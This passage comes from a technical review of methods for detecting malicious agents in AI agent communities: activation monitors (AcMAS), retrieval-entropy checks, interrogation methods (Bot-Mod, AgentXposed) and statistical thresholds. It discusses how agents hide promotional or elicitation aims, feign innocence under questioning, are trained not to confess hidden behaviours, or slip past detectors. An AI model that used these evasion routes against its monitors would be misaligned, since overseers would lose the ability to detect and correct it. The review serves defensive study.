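AcMAS did far better than the other methods, and the gap widened when agents did not act in rounds. G-Safeguard and BlindGuard use the network of messages at each round, which is hard to reconstruct when some agents act several times while others wait. AcMAS scores each agent separately, so the timing hardly affected it.

The results for G-Safeguard and BlindGuard varied widely around their averages. G-Safeguard's false positive rate averaged 0.20, with a standard deviation of 0.33. Because the rate cannot fall below zero, a spread that large means G-Safeguard flagged more than half of the benign agents in at least one run. An operator could not rely on the 20% average to plan how many flags reviewers would have to check.

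G-Safeguard's AUROC of 0.94 would look respectable in a summary, yet the detector flagged one benign agent in five.

The test suited AcMAS in some respects. The attacks were disguised in the text, the only content the other two detectors can read, while AcMAS had access to the models' internal activity. The benign agents were also performing ordinary tasks, whereas an agent with an odd but harmless memory file might have unusual activations too. The computer-use probe that could not tell attacks from scrambled text shows why a test of activations needs such cases.

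Even AcMAS has too many false positives for a community where malicious agents are rare. With 10,000 agents, 100 of them malicious, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 396 of the 9,900 benign ones, so about 19% of its flags (95 of 491) would be correct. For half the flags to be correct at the same detection rate, the false positive rate would have to fall from 4% to just under 1%.

The precision in the paper is 96%, which is higher than its stated mixture of agents allows. Rearranging the formula for precision gives the ratio of malicious to benign cases:

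malicious ÷ benign = (precision × false positive rate) ÷ ((1 − precision) × detection rate)

With AcMAS's figures, this is (0.96 × 0.04) ÷ (0.04 × 0.95), or about 1.01, so roughly half the cases would have to be malicious. The stated maximum is 40%, which would give a precision of 94%, while 20% would give 86%. Rounding is too small to explain the gap. The same calculation gives 37% to 39% for the other two detectors in rounds, which is within the stated range, but their results vary so much that the estimate is rough. AcMAS's rates may come from a different mixture, or one of its figures may be wrong. Either way, the precision calculated for 1% prevalence is only as reliable as the published false positive rate.

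### Loss of accuracy in a new domain

The benign average reflects the kind of work its records came from. In an appendix, *When Agents Go Rogue* tests what happens when the work changes. It builds the average from 100 benign records of agents answering CSQA questions, then tests AcMAS on InjecAgent, where agents use tools, and PoisonRAG, where agents answer questions using stored information. Of the available test sets, these two had benign averages furthest from CSQA's.

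At first, AcMAS flagged every benign agent in both new domains. The experimenters gradually added benign records from each new domain to the average and repeated the test.

| Benign records added from the new domain | False positive rate on InjecAgent | False positive rate on PoisonRAG |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 83% |
| 100 | 100% | 19% |
| 150 | 70% | 8% |
| 200 | 16% | 7% |
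| 250 | 10% | 6% |
| 300 | 7% | 6% |

AcMAS had an F1 score of 0.49 when it flagged every agent. Any detector that does this scores 0.49 if about 32% of the agents are malicious, so the score is not evidence that AcMAS could tell malicious agents from benign ones.

The automatic update cannot repair such a failure because it learns from unflagged agents, and here there are none. Someone has to supply known benign agents from the new domain. The paper suggests discarding the old average and calculating a new one from 50 to 100 benign records, which would need less data than diluting it. A company introducing one new task can manage this, but an open community with 200 topics might need 10,000 to 20,000 verified records, and agents often move between topics.

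Changing the model can cause a similar problem. AcMAS needs a separate average for each model because different models represent the same text with different numbers. Detectors that read messages are vulnerable too. Pan and colleagues warn that companies may update the models behind their services without notice, which could make a detector's performance unstable.

### Who can use activations

The operator of an open community rarely has access to its agents' activations, because the language models run on the owners' machines or an AI company's servers. Many AI companies don't give customers access to activations. *When Agents Go Rogue* therefore recommends AcMAS for open-weight models, whose activations are available to whoever runs them, especially when an organisation runs the models itself to protect private data or save money.

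If the operator asked owners to submit their agents' activations, a malicious owner could submit activations from a harmless agent. The operator could instead run each post through its own model and read the activations there. But that model would receive only the public text, not the instructions behind it, so the operator would lose the main advantage of activations over message embeddings.

AcMAS is therefore more useful on a platform that also runs its members' models, or inside a company that operates all the agents. Detection added only about 0.2% to the time the model took to reply. AcMAS can also try to correct an agent's activations instead of removing the agent.

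### Compromised agents that become too uniform

The methods described so far mostly treat distance from normal behaviour as suspicious, so they risk flagging benign agents that behave unusually. Ma and colleagues instead use repetitive behaviour as the cue in their defence against infectious images, because an infected agent retrieves the attacker's image whatever the conversation is about. A benign agent's behaviour changes with the context.

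To test for this, each agent simulates conversations between pairs of personas before it meets the other agents. It plays several personas with different names and personalities. In each pair, one persona plans a question, retrieves an image from the agent's stored collection and asks about it, and the other replies. The detector then calculates two measures.

Retrieval entropy shows how varied the images are. If *p* is the share of pairs that retrieved a particular image, then

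retrieval entropy = −sum of (*p* × log *p*) over all retrieved images

With four pairs, the entropy is 0 if all retrieve the same image and about 1.39 (the natural logarithm of 4) if each retrieves a different one. Semantic diversity, the equivalent measure for text, is 1 minus the average similarity between the embeddings of the pairs' conversations, so it is 0 if the embeddings are all identical.

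The detector flags an agent only if both measures are unusually low compared with those of benign agents. Ma and colleagues tested the contribution of each part:

| Rule | Detection rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Low retrieval entropy only | 96.7% | 12.3% |
| Low semantic diversity only | 91.3% | 7.5% |
| Both low | 95.4% | 6.8% |
| Both low, but with identical personas | 22.9% | 18.8% |

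Requiring both conditions keeps the detector from flagging a benign agent that always chooses the same picture but has varied conversations about it. The rehearsals also have to be varied, because when all the personas were identical, benign agents had no reason to vary their behaviour and the detector became almost useless.

The combined rule caught 95.4% of infected agents, while semantic diversity alone caught 91.3%. This could not happen if both tests used the same thresholds and the same simulated agents, because every agent that meets both conditions also meets the semantic diversity condition. The thresholds or the agents must therefore have differed, so the reduction in false positives may not come entirely from combining the measures.

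The full method flagged 5.7% to 7.1% of benign agents across eight versions of the attack. In a separate test, using eight personas instead of four reduced the false positive rate from 7.3% to 5.5% and raised the detection rate from 90.8% to 99.6%, but the check took twice as long.

This cue does not flag agents that are unlike everyone else but still respond to context. An agent that writes in verse about medieval plumbing might be far from the community's average, yet say different things to different partners. A benign agent with a repetitive job, such as posting the same price report every hour, is more likely to be wrongly flagged. Odile falls somewhere between these cases because it keeps returning to Larch, while its advice about tax and hardware varies.

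Fenwick would probably escape detection, since it gives varied answers and mentions Larch only where a wallet is relevant. The infectious image has to be retrieved repeatedly to spread, and Ma and colleagues argue that an attacker would find it difficult to make it both reliable and varied in its effects. An owner would not find it difficult to make an agent promote a product reliably while varying its answers.

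The method also needs access to the agent's chat history and image collection, and someone has to run the rehearsals. A forum operator could try to approximate it by comparing an agent's public posts across different threads, but that would work only for agents that had posted in enough different settings. Ma and colleagues tested the cue only on attacks that spread through images.

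## Questioning a suspected agent

A moderator who cannot settle a case by watching an agent can ask it about its post. The agent answers under the same hidden instructions that shaped the post, so its answers may reveal more about those instructions. Bot-Mod, the method of Al-Lawati and colleagues, asks up to three questions and calculates which aim best explains the answers. An earlier method, AgentXposed, looks for changes in the agent's apparent personality. Questioning can clear a benign agent, but it can also make one look malicious if it answers strangely.

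### Five intents and a starting estimate

Bot-Mod assumes that every post or comment has one of five intents, of which only the last is benign:

- Subtle promotion steers readers towards something the agent benefits from while sounding neutral.
- Narrative pushing moves readers towards a particular position while sounding even-handed.
- Elicitation gets others to reveal sensitive details, such as passwords or configuration settings.
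- Spam repeats a few largely irrelevant offers as often as possible.
- Organic contribution takes part in the discussion with no outside objective and nothing to conceal.

Al-Lawati and colleagues drew up this list from real Moltbook histories. GPT-5-mini grouped each user's posts in a community by their apparent aim, and human annotators merged the groups into the five types.

Bot-Mod starts from the content alone, showing the post and the community's name to a moderator model, Qwen3-8B, and reading off the probability the model gives each of five intents. These raw probabilities are far too confident, so Bot-Mod divides their logarithms by 7.86 and converts the results back into probabilities that add up to 1. It then mixes in a 10% share spread evenly over the five intents. If the model gives one intent a million times the probability of each of the others, that intent starts at only 55%.

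The even share gives each intent at least 2%, so the four malicious intents together get at least 8%, even for the most innocent post. That is eight times too high in a community where 1% of agents are malicious.

### Three kinds of question

The moderator then questions the agent, which still has its own instructions and can see its earlier answers. It asks the three kinds of question in a fixed order and picks one of four wordings for each at random:

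1. An unexpected question about process asks, for example, how the agent chose where to post and what it did next. An agent with a cover story may have nothing prepared for this.
2. A request for checkable specifics asks for the exact links or resources the agent has shared in the community, and the threads where it shared them.
3. A Scharff claim states, with some confidence, that the agent is there to serve a goal outside the conversation, and invites it to correct the moderator. The technique takes its name from Hanns Scharff, a German interrogator in the Second World War.

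Spammers were the easiest to identify, mainly from their answers to the first and third kinds of question. Agents trying to elicit secrets were the hardest to identify, and in new communities their answers slightly favoured the wrong conclusion.

The request for specifics produced the weakest evidence. Bot-Mod scores only the answer's wording and doesn't look up the links. A platform operator could check the links against its own records, which might make this the most useful of the three questions.

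### How an answer changes the estimate

To score an answer, Bot-Mod has the moderator model play five agents in turn, one for each intent. Each prompt contains instructions for an agent with that intent, the post and the question. Bot-Mod then supplies the real agent's answer and measures the probability the model assigns to each token. The answer's score for that intent is the average logarithm of these probabilities. The model generates no text at this stage, so the agent cannot simply use its answer to order a verdict of "benign".

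Some intents make almost any answer look more probable, so Bot-Mod subtracts a typical score for each intent and kind of question, calculated from answers in its training data. Suppose an answer scores −1.10 for promotion and −1.15 for organic contribution, and answers to this kind of question typically score −1.20 and −1.26. The raw scores favour promotion by 0.05, but the corrected scores, 0.10 and 0.11, slightly favour the benign intent, organic contribution.

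Bot-Mod updates each intent's probability with the corrected score:

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(15.4 × (score − typical score))

The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to", since Bot-Mod rescales the five results to add up to 1.

An example with two intents shows the effect of the weight of 15.4. Suppose the post alone makes the agent 30% likely to be malicious, so the odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70, or 0.43. After the correction, the first answer fits the malicious intent better by 0.05 per token, so each token is on average about 5% more probable under that intent. This multiplies the odds by exp(15.4 × 0.05), or 2.16, and raises them to 0.93, a probability of 48%. A second answer that fits equally well raises the odds to 2.0, a probability of 67%. Bot-Mod flags at 50%, so it flags the agent only after the second answer.

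The weight is low because tokens in a sentence depend heavily on one another. If the tokens in a 200-token answer were independent pieces of evidence, the formula would need a weight of 200, and the first answer alone would multiply the odds by about 22,000. Al-Lawati and colleagues chose the weight that best predicted the true intents in their training data after a single answer. With that weight, a whole answer counts as much as about 15 independent tokens.

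Bot-Mod stops questioning an agent when its confidence reaches 98% or after three questions. Only 21% of cases in familiar communities and 22% in new ones reached that confidence. The verdicts in these cases were correct 93% of the time, although at that confidence they should be correct at least 98% of the time. One possible reason is that the formula treats each answer as independent evidence, while an agent that gives one odd answer is likely to give another.

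### The personas in the test

Because nobody knows the true intents of real Moltbook agents, Al-Lawati and colleagues created their own agents. GPT-5 wrote personas, each with a role and an intent suited to a particular Moltbook community, and GPT-5.1 checked that each persona matched its role and intent. They discarded any persona whose intent GPT-5.1 could not confirm.

Each persona ran on three small models, Qwen3-8B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. For the familiar communities, which include m/general, m/coding and m/crypto, the personas wrote 534 benign and 411 malicious posts. They also wrote the same number of comments in reply to real Moltbook posts. A second set of personas came from communities that were not used to fit Bot-Mod's constants.

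The 1,068 benign items in the familiar communities come from only 178 personas, so they provide much less independent evidence than items from 1,068 different personas would. Discarding unclear personas probably also made the test easier. Odile, with its harmless fixation on one wallet, might not have passed the check.

### Effects on detection and false positives

The table compares four methods, all with Qwen3-8B as the moderator. The first asks the model for a single label based on the content. The detection rates for Bot-Mod's starting estimate are approximate because they are derived from its published F1 scores and false positive rates.

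| Method | False positive rate, familiar communities | Detection rate, familiar communities | False positive rate, new communities | Detection rate, new communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label from content | 5.5% | 49.8% | 9.2% | 53.8% |
| Bot-Mod's starting estimate | 6.6% | about 53% | 12.2% | about 57% |
| Bot-Mod after questioning | 9.1% | 67.2% | 7.0% | 58.3% |
| AgentXposed | 23.9% | 47.3% | 25.4% | 47.7% |

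In familiar communities, questioning caught many more malicious agents but also flagged more benign ones. In new communities, it hardly changed the detection rate but removed over two-fifths of the false positives. This may be because the starting estimate was based on what ordinary posts look like in the familiar communities. It would then have wrongly flagged unfamiliar posts elsewhere as malicious, and the answers would have corrected some of these errors.

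If 1% of agents were malicious, questioning would raise an operator's precision from about 4.5% to 7.7% in new communities, but lower it from about 7.5% to 7.0% in familiar ones.

Bot-Mod's higher detection rate in familiar communities comes partly from flagging more readily. With its threshold adjusted to produce as many false positives as the single label, Bot-Mod catches 60% of malicious items in familiar communities, compared with 50% for the single label, and 66% in new communities, compared with 54%. Questioning therefore does add evidence, but an operator could not make the same adjustment because it used the test results.

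Later questions added less to detection. When Al-Lawati and colleagues let Bot-Mod stop at 85% confidence, it asked an average of 0.91 questions per item in familiar communities instead of 2.85. Its false positive rate fell from 9.1% to 7.0%, and its F1 score implies a detection rate of about 63%. Full questioning with a stricter flagging threshold does about equally well, so the extra questions mainly helped to identify an agent's specific malicious intent, which may matter to a reviewer but doesn't improve the decision to flag. The full procedure also takes about 18 calls to the moderator model per item, which is a reason to use questioning as a second check on agents that a method needing less computation has picked out.

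In familiar communities, Bot-Mod wrongly flagged 14.6% of benign comments and 3.6% of benign posts, or roughly 78 comments and 19 posts. The single label had wrongly flagged 7.7% and 3.4%, so questioning barely changed the error rate on posts but nearly doubled it on comments. A short comment gives the moderator little evidence, so the verdict depends more on the answers. If most of a community's activity consists of brief replies, its operator should expect a false positive rate closer to 14.6%.

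### Reading the answers as a judge

A simpler design would show the questions and answers to a model and ask for a verdict. Al-Lawati and colleagues tested this as Bot-Mod-judge. Their score gives 70% weight to separating malicious from benign items and 30% to naming the right intent. In familiar communities, the judge scored 0.655, Bot-Mod 0.735 and the starting estimate 0.610. In new communities, the scores were 0.661, 0.684 and 0.604, and the difference between the judge and Bot-Mod was within the noise. Much of the benefit therefore comes from the questioning itself.

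The way a model reads the answers matters much more for false positives. In another test, the methods that had judged only the content also received Bot-Mod's three questions and the agent's answers:

| Method | Familiar: content only | Familiar: with answers | New: content only | New: with answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single label | 5.5% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 18.2% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 6.1% | 23.9% | 8.4% | 22.4% |
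| Label, criticism and revision | 18.5% | 69.1% | 21.2% | 70.5% |
| Bot-Mod | – | 9.1% | – | 7.0% |

The single label and step-by-step reasoning improved on the combined score when they had the interview answers, but their false positive rates became two to four times as high. The interview itself may make an agent look guilty, because the last question accuses it of hiding something. Bot-Mod partly allows for this by comparing each answer with typical answers to the same kind of question, including those from benign agents facing the same accusation.

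Bot-Mod's false positive rate also depends heavily on the moderator model. With Llama-3.1-8B in place of Qwen3-8B, it flagged 26.7% of benign items in familiar communities and 24.4% in new ones. With Mistral-7B it flagged 34.7% and 40.2%, about four times and almost six times the rates with Qwen3-8B. Yet the Mistral version had the highest combined scores of the three, at 0.738 and 0.712, so an operator who chose the moderator by that score would get the most false flags. Al-Lawati and colleagues refitted Bot-Mod's constants for each model, so constants carried over from another model cannot explain the difference. An operator who changes the moderator model therefore needs to measure the false positive rate again.

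### Agents that expect to be questioned

A malicious agent could act harmless whenever a moderator questions it. Al-Lawati and colleagues added a sentence to malicious agents' instructions telling them to do this, but it made little difference overall. It helped agents that had written comments more than those that had written posts, because a post often contains evidence that a later denial cannot remove.

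This was a mild test, because a real attacker could read all twelve published questions and prepare consistent answers, or write the replies by hand. Choosing the wording at random protects only against an agent that has prepared for some of the questions. The agents also ran on small models, and a more capable model would probably be better at keeping up a cover story.

The malicious personas also got their aims from written instructions, and Al-Lawati and colleagues leave agents with deeper misalignment to future work. Training can build an aim into the model itself. *AuditBench* (2026) trained hidden behaviours into versions of Llama and Qwen 3 14B, then trained them further so that they would rarely confess when asked. Bot-Mod looks for small differences in wording, so it does not need a confession. But nobody has shown that those differences remain after this kind of training, so an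 interview that finds nothing suspicious is weak evidence that an agent is benign.

### AgentXposed and changes in personality

In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built AgentXposed to find an agent that undermines a team while appearing to help. Their malicious agents argued for worse solutions, redirected the team to a different problem, presented invented facts as common knowledge or wasted time with needless analysis.

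AgentXposed uses HEXACO, a model of human personality with six traits: honesty-humility, emotionality, extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness and openness. It works in four steps:

1. A judge model reads the agent's role and early messages and scores each trait from 0 to 10.
2. As the conversation continues, the judge updates the scores. The detector takes the absolute change in each trait since the start and averages the six changes.
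3. If the average exceeds 1, a model questions the agent using the Reid technique, a police method that assumes the suspect is guilty. The model challenges inconsistencies, presents evidence of possible deception and plays down the offence to encourage an admission.
4. The judge scores the traits again after each answer, and the final verdict depends on the size of the change.

The calculation ignores the direction of a change, so an agent can exceed the limit whether its scores rise or fall. Suppose an agent starts with scores of 7, 5, 6, 7, 7 and 6, in the order above. If it later scores 5, 6, 6, 5, 5 and 5, the changes are 2, 1, 0, 2, 2 and 1, an average of 1.33, which exceeds the limit. If it instead scores 9, 5, 7, 9, 8 and 7, it seems more honest, agreeable and conscientious than before, but the average change is 1.17, which also exceeds the limit.

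In their own tests, Xie and colleagues found that 75% to 84% of the detector's flags were correct for these four kinds of attack, and that it caught 56% to 78% of the malicious agents. Time-wasters were the hardest to catch. HEXACO worked better than two other personality models, the Big Five and Myers-Briggs.

AgentXposed did much worse in the Moltbook-based test, where it flagged about a quarter of benign items and caught less than half of the malicious ones. The comparison is somewhat unfair because Xie and colleagues designed it for longer team discussions with a shared task and used GPT-4o for the evaluation, whereas Al-Lawati and colleagues used Qwen3-8B and took the starting scores from a single post or comment. Still, a forum moderator often has only a short post to start from, and a flag is weak evidence if the detector is only twice as likely to flag a malicious agent as a benign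 one.

Disagreement alone can lower the scores. Xie and colleagues describe a malicious agent that answered a history question with the Battle of Uhud when the correct answer was the Battle of Badr. The judge lowered its scores for honesty, agreeableness and conscientiousness because the agent rejected the accepted answer and argued selectively for another. A benign agent that was sincerely wrong, or right when everyone else was wrong, might lose the same points. The interrogation instructions tell the model to explore "patterns of disagreement with consensus".

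The scores are also a questionable measure of personality, because the judge is instructed to look for deception and to lower the honesty score when it finds any. A drop in that score may therefore reflect the judge's suspicion rather than a change in the agent, but the detector still counts it as evidence that the suspicion is correct.

### Innocent reasons for a change

A language model's personality scores can change without any malice. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, gave personality questionnaires to 25 open models and collected more than two million responses. Changing only the order of the questions could shift the scores considerably. For models with fewer than 50 billion parameters, keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made the responses much more variable. All three agent models in the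 Moltbook-based test are in this size range. These results do not give an error rate for AgentXposed, because the models described themselves, whereas AgentXposed has a judge rate them.

Ratings by an observer can drift as well. *Stable Personas* (2026) followed models for 18 turns as they played people with strong or moderate traits. The models kept describing themselves the same way, but observers saw the traits fade between turn 6 and turn 18. A detector that rates behaviour from outside could register this fading as a change of character.

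The setting can affect a model's measured personality too. *PTCBENCH* (2026) placed models in different locations and life events and measured their personality again. The changes were largest in some agent systems, especially those built with the AutoGen framework, whose conscientiousness scores fell sharply in several locations. An agent that moves from a philosophy thread to a trading thread might change in a similar way while its aims stay the same.

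Questioning an agent can itself change the character it takes on. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) measured how closely a model's internal activity matched its usual helpful-assistant character during conversations of up to 15 turns. Three models stayed close to that character when they helped with coding or writing, but drifted away in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. Messages that pressed a model to reflect on its own processes were among those that caused drift. The latest message predicted how close the model was to that character much better than it predicted the change from the previous reply. A moderator who asks an agent why it behaves as it does may therefore get an answer from a different character than the one that wrote the post.

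The obvious remedy is to compare an agent with benign agents that have answered the same questions. Bot-Mod does something similar when it corrects for typical answers. AgentXposed compares each agent only with its own earlier behaviour, so any change caused by the questions is treated as evidence against the agent. Xie and colleagues recognise part of the problem, since they expect shifting roles and personas to require more flexible baselines and thresholds.

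A fixed idea of a normal personality would not work on Moltbook either because, according to Fortune, owners typically give their agents simple personality traits to make them more distinctive. An agent told to be blunt and secretive would score low on agreeableness from the start, and becoming polite when a moderator addressed it might be a noticeable change.

The Reid technique has a poor record with people. *Interview and interrogation methods and their effects on true and false confessions* (Catlin, Wilson and colleagues, 2024) combined 29 laboratory studies in which the researchers knew who was guilty. Accusatory methods, of which the Reid technique is the best-known example, raised the odds of a false confession to about three times those under direct questioning and more than four times those in interviews designed to gather information. Accusatory methods also produced fewer true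 confessions than information-gathering interviews, although that difference could have been due to chance.

Most of the participants were American college students, so the figures do not apply to language models. They are still a reason to test neutral questions first, especially because a model trained to be agreeable may accept a suggestion that it did something wrong. In its third question, Bot-Mod also accuses the agent, though it asks the agent to correct it and does not press for a confession.

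### Benign agents that fit no category

Bot-Mod's closed list of intents is another source of false positives. Its only benign intent describes an agent with no outside objective, but many harmless agents have one. An agent may openly look for customers, collect answers to a survey or report news for its owner's website. If such an agent truthfully tells the moderator its purpose, the answer could fit one of the malicious intents better than the benign one.

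Odile might suffer from this. If asked whether it serves a goal outside the conversation, it could reply that its owner lost money through another wallet and now trusts Larch. That answer is honest, but an agent told to promote a wallet while sounding neutral might say much the same. Fenwick, whose owner earns fees from Larch, could use it as a cover story. Bot-Mod also judges each post without the agent's history, so its verdict would not reflect how often Fenwick had recommended Larch.

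The list can also cause misses. An agent that persuades others to make needless tool calls fits none of the four malicious descriptions well, and Bot-Mod cannot answer "something else". Al-Lawati and colleagues acknowledge the closed list as a limitation, along with the lack of a category for agents that cause accidental harm despite benign instructions.

Some benign agents cannot answer the questions correctly. An agent with a compressed memory may no longer have a record of which links it shared or where, and a language model asked how it chose a thread may make up a plausible reason. If the operator checks the answers, an honest agent could appear to be lying. A wrong answer should count against an agent only if benign agents with the same kind of memory usually answer that question correctly.

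Other agents may refuse to answer. An owner could reasonably tell an agent not to discuss its instructions, its sources or the owner's business with strangers, and the agent cannot be sure that a message comes from the real moderator. Bot-Mod would score a refusal like any other answer. Its description of the benign intent includes having nothing to conceal, so a refusal would probably fit the malicious intents better. The correction for typical answers gives little protection if few agents in the training data refused.

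An operator can reduce this problem by sending questions through a channel that agents can verify, and by publishing in advance what a moderator may ask. The test set should include benign agents that refuse, forget or openly serve an outside aim, because the published false positive rates do not show how often Bot-Mod would flag them.

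## Setting the threshold for a chosen false positive rate

Many developers choose the detector threshold that gives the best overall result on their test data. An operator with a limit on false flags needs the threshold that catches the most malicious agents within that limit, and this threshold may be quite different.

### Best overall score or fixed budget

*When Agents Go Rogue* reports that AcMAS flagged 12% of benign agents at a threshold of 0.08 and about 5% at 0.12. At 0.16, it missed 15% of malicious agents. The developers chose 0.12 because it gave the highest F1, 0.95. In a community with 9,900 benign agents, that threshold would produce about 500 false flags per check, compared with the 33 that reviewers had time for in the earlier example.

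An appendix to the paper describes maximising F1 as equivalent to maximising the detection rate minus the false positive rate. In general it isn't, because F1 depends on prevalence and the difference between the two rates does not. Suppose a detector has two possible thresholds:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False positive rate | Difference | F1 if 50% are malicious | F1 if 1% are malicious |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
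| Lower | 95% | 5% | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.28 |
| Higher | 85% | 0.5% | 0.845 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

The difference between the true and false positive rates is larger at the lower threshold in both communities, but F1 is better at the higher threshold when malicious agents are rare. The two measures can disagree even when half the cases are malicious. For example, a true positive rate of 90% with a false positive rate of 20% gives a higher F1 than 75% with 4%, but a slightly smaller difference (70 percentage points rather than 71).

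Neither measure accounts for how many false flags the operator can handle. The difference between the detection rate and the false positive rate gives equal weight to a percentage point of each. With 100 malicious agents and 9,900 benign ones, that means accepting 99 more false flags to catch one more malicious agent.

In the Neyman-Pearson approach, the operator fixes the false positive rate first and then maximises detection. Once the detector produces scores, the operator needs only benign cases to set the threshold. This helps because an operator can run benign agents but rarely has a representative collection of hidden malicious ones. The operator still needs malicious cases to measure how many the detector catches.

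### A quantile of benign scores

The simplest method is to set the threshold at a quantile of the calibration set's scores, the value below which a given share of them falls. With 1,000 benign agents and a 1% limit on false positives, the operator sets the threshold so that ten of the agents score above it.

Ma and colleagues' defence against infectious images flags an agent only if its retrieval entropy and its semantic diversity both fall below the same chosen quantile of benign values. They do not state which quantile they used, and the false positive rate cannot be calculated from the quantile alone. If each measure separately flags 5% of benign agents, the combined rule could flag anything from none to 5%, depending on how often the same agents have low values on both. The operator therefore has to measure the combined rule's false positive rate on benign agents.

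Setting the threshold at a quantile also works poorly when a score can take only a few values. An agent with the default four personas forms two pairs, so its retrieval entropy under Ma and colleagues' formula is either 0 or 0.69. If 12% of benign agents have an entropy of 0, a threshold on entropy alone can flag none, 12% or all of them, but not 1%.

Even with a continuous score, a threshold set at a quantile of the benign calibration scores often gives a false positive rate above the chosen one, because the calibration set is only a sample. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated 1,000 datasets of 1,000 cases each, about half of them benign. For each dataset, they chose the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of the benign cases. The actual false positive rate was below 5% for only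 about half of these thresholds. Cross-validation, which averages the error over several parts of the data, did no better.

The method also assumes that future benign agents resemble those in the calibration set. If the set is missing a kind of benign agent, the quantile doesn't account for it.

### Neyman-Pearson thresholds with a stated confidence

Tong and colleagues first train the detector, then score a separate set of benign cases to set the threshold. They choose a slightly higher threshold to correct for sampling error.

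Suppose the limit on the false positive rate is 1%. Exactly 1% of all benign agents score above some unknown cut-off. If the operator uses the highest of *n* calibration scores as the threshold, the threshold is too low only if all *n* scores lie below that cut-off. As in a test with no false flags, the chance of this falls below 5% when *n* reaches 299. An operator who flags only agents that score above all 299 can therefore be 95% confident that the false positive rate is no more than 1%.

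With a larger set, the operator can allow a few benign scores above the threshold. If the limit is α and the accepted risk of exceeding it is δ, the number allowed is the largest *m* for which

∑ C(*n*, *j*) × α<sup>*j*</sup> × (1 − α)<sup>*n* − *j*</sup> ≤ δ, summed over *j* = 0, 1, …, *m*

Here C(*n*, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* cases from *n*. The sum is the probability that at most *m* calibration scores exceed the true cut-off. The table shows the results for a 1% limit with 95% confidence.

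| Benign calibration cases | Scores allowed above the threshold | Average true false positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 0 | 0.33% |
| 1,000 | 4 | 0.50% |
| 3,000 | 20 | 0.70% |
| 10,000 | 83 | 0.84% |

With only 299 benign cases, the threshold is usually much stricter than necessary, so the detector misses malicious agents that it could have caught while keeping the false positive rate within 1%. Using more benign cases brings the average false positive rate closer to 1% and lets the detector catch some of those agents.

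A lower false positive limit requires more benign cases. The earlier limit of 0.33%, based on reviewers' available time, requires at least 907 cases, and the 0.075% limit for automatic suspension requires at least 3,993. To keep the yearly false positive rate below 1% with independent weekly checks, the rate per check had to be 0.019%, which requires nearly 15,800 cases.

An operator who hasn't chosen a maximum false positive rate can plot the trade-off between false positives and detections. For each threshold, Tong and colleagues calculate a high-confidence upper bound on the false positive rate, along with upper and lower bounds on the detection rate. An ordinary curve of measured rates can make a threshold appear to meet a limit when its true false positive rate may well exceed it.

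The guarantee requires the benign cases to be independent draws from the same population as future benign agents, which Tong and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. If 299 agents belong to only 30 owners, they provide less evidence than the formula assumes. The 1% false positive rate is also an average over all benign agents, so the same benign agent could be flagged every time without breaking the guarantee.

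### Leaving some agents undecided

When benign and malicious scores overlap heavily, no single threshold can keep both false positives and missed detections low. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (Rava and Gang, 2026) uses two thresholds. The detector flags agents that score above the upper threshold, clears those that score below the lower one and leaves the rest undecided.

The method was tested on COMPAS, a dataset used to predict whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with a limit of 25% on each type of error. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, a standard Neyman-Pearson rule usually kept one error rate below 25%, but the other was well above it. When the method could leave some cases undecided, both error rates were typically below 25%.

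These error rates count only the cases that receive a decision. If a detector decides on 2,000 of 9,900 benign agents and flags 20 of those 2,000, its error rate among decided benign agents is 1%, but its ordinary false positive rate, which counts all benign agents, is only 0.2%. A limit on the error rate among decided benign agents is therefore at least as strict as the same limit on the ordinary false positive rate.

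Fenwick and Odile behave so similarly in public that "undecided" may be the most accurate verdict for both. An operator could reserve more intensive checks, such as questioning, for undecided agents.

Setting both thresholds requires labelled malicious cases as well as benign ones. The guarantee still holds if malicious agents become more or less common, because it applies to each group separately. It fails if either group's behaviour changes, for instance when owners switch to a new model or attackers adopt a new disguise.

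### Conformal p-values

A conformal p-value expresses an agent's score as a rank among the calibration scores. If higher scores are more suspicious,

*p* = (1 + number of calibration scores at least as high as the agent's) ÷ (*n* + 1)

Suppose 4 of the 999 benign agents in the calibration set score at least as high as the agent being checked. Counting that agent as well, its p-value is 5 ÷ 1,000, or 0.005. If the agent comes from the same population as the calibration set, its score is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 ranks. The operator can therefore keep the average false positive rate at or below 1% by flagging agents with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

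A p-value of 0.005 means that about 0.5% of benign agents would look at least as suspicious as this one, not that this agent has a 0.5% chance of being benign. Among 9,900 benign agents, about 50 would have a p-value that low, so when malicious agents are rare, most agents with such a p-value may still be benign.

The p-value tests whether the agent comes from the same population as the calibration set. Odile might get a p-value of 0.001 because no agent in that set is so fixed on one product. That would correctly identify Odile as unusual, but treating it as proof of malice would repeat the earlier mistake.

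The 1% false positive rate is also an average over many possible calibration sets, while an operator usually has only one. According to *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021), if scores are continuous, the true rate for a single set follows a beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where *n* is the number of calibration cases, α is the target rate, and ℓ is (*n* + 1) × α rounded down. With 100 calibration cases and a target of 10%, the true rate has about a 6% chance of exceeding 15%. With 1,600 cases and a target of 1%, it has about a 3% chance of exceeding 1.5%. The relative error depends on how many calibration cases lie above the threshold, so lower targets need larger calibration sets.

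Bates and colleagues also provide stricter p-values that are valid at every threshold at once for a chosen share of calibration sets. In their example, with 1,000 calibration cases and 90% confidence, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038, and the smallest possible p-value rises from about 0.001 to 0.0046. The operator gains a guarantee for the calibration set in use but needs stronger evidence to flag an agent.

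### Flagging many agents at once

An operator who checks a whole community may care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the share of benign agents flagged. The false discovery rate is the expected share of wrong flags, counted as zero when there are none. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure limits it in three steps:

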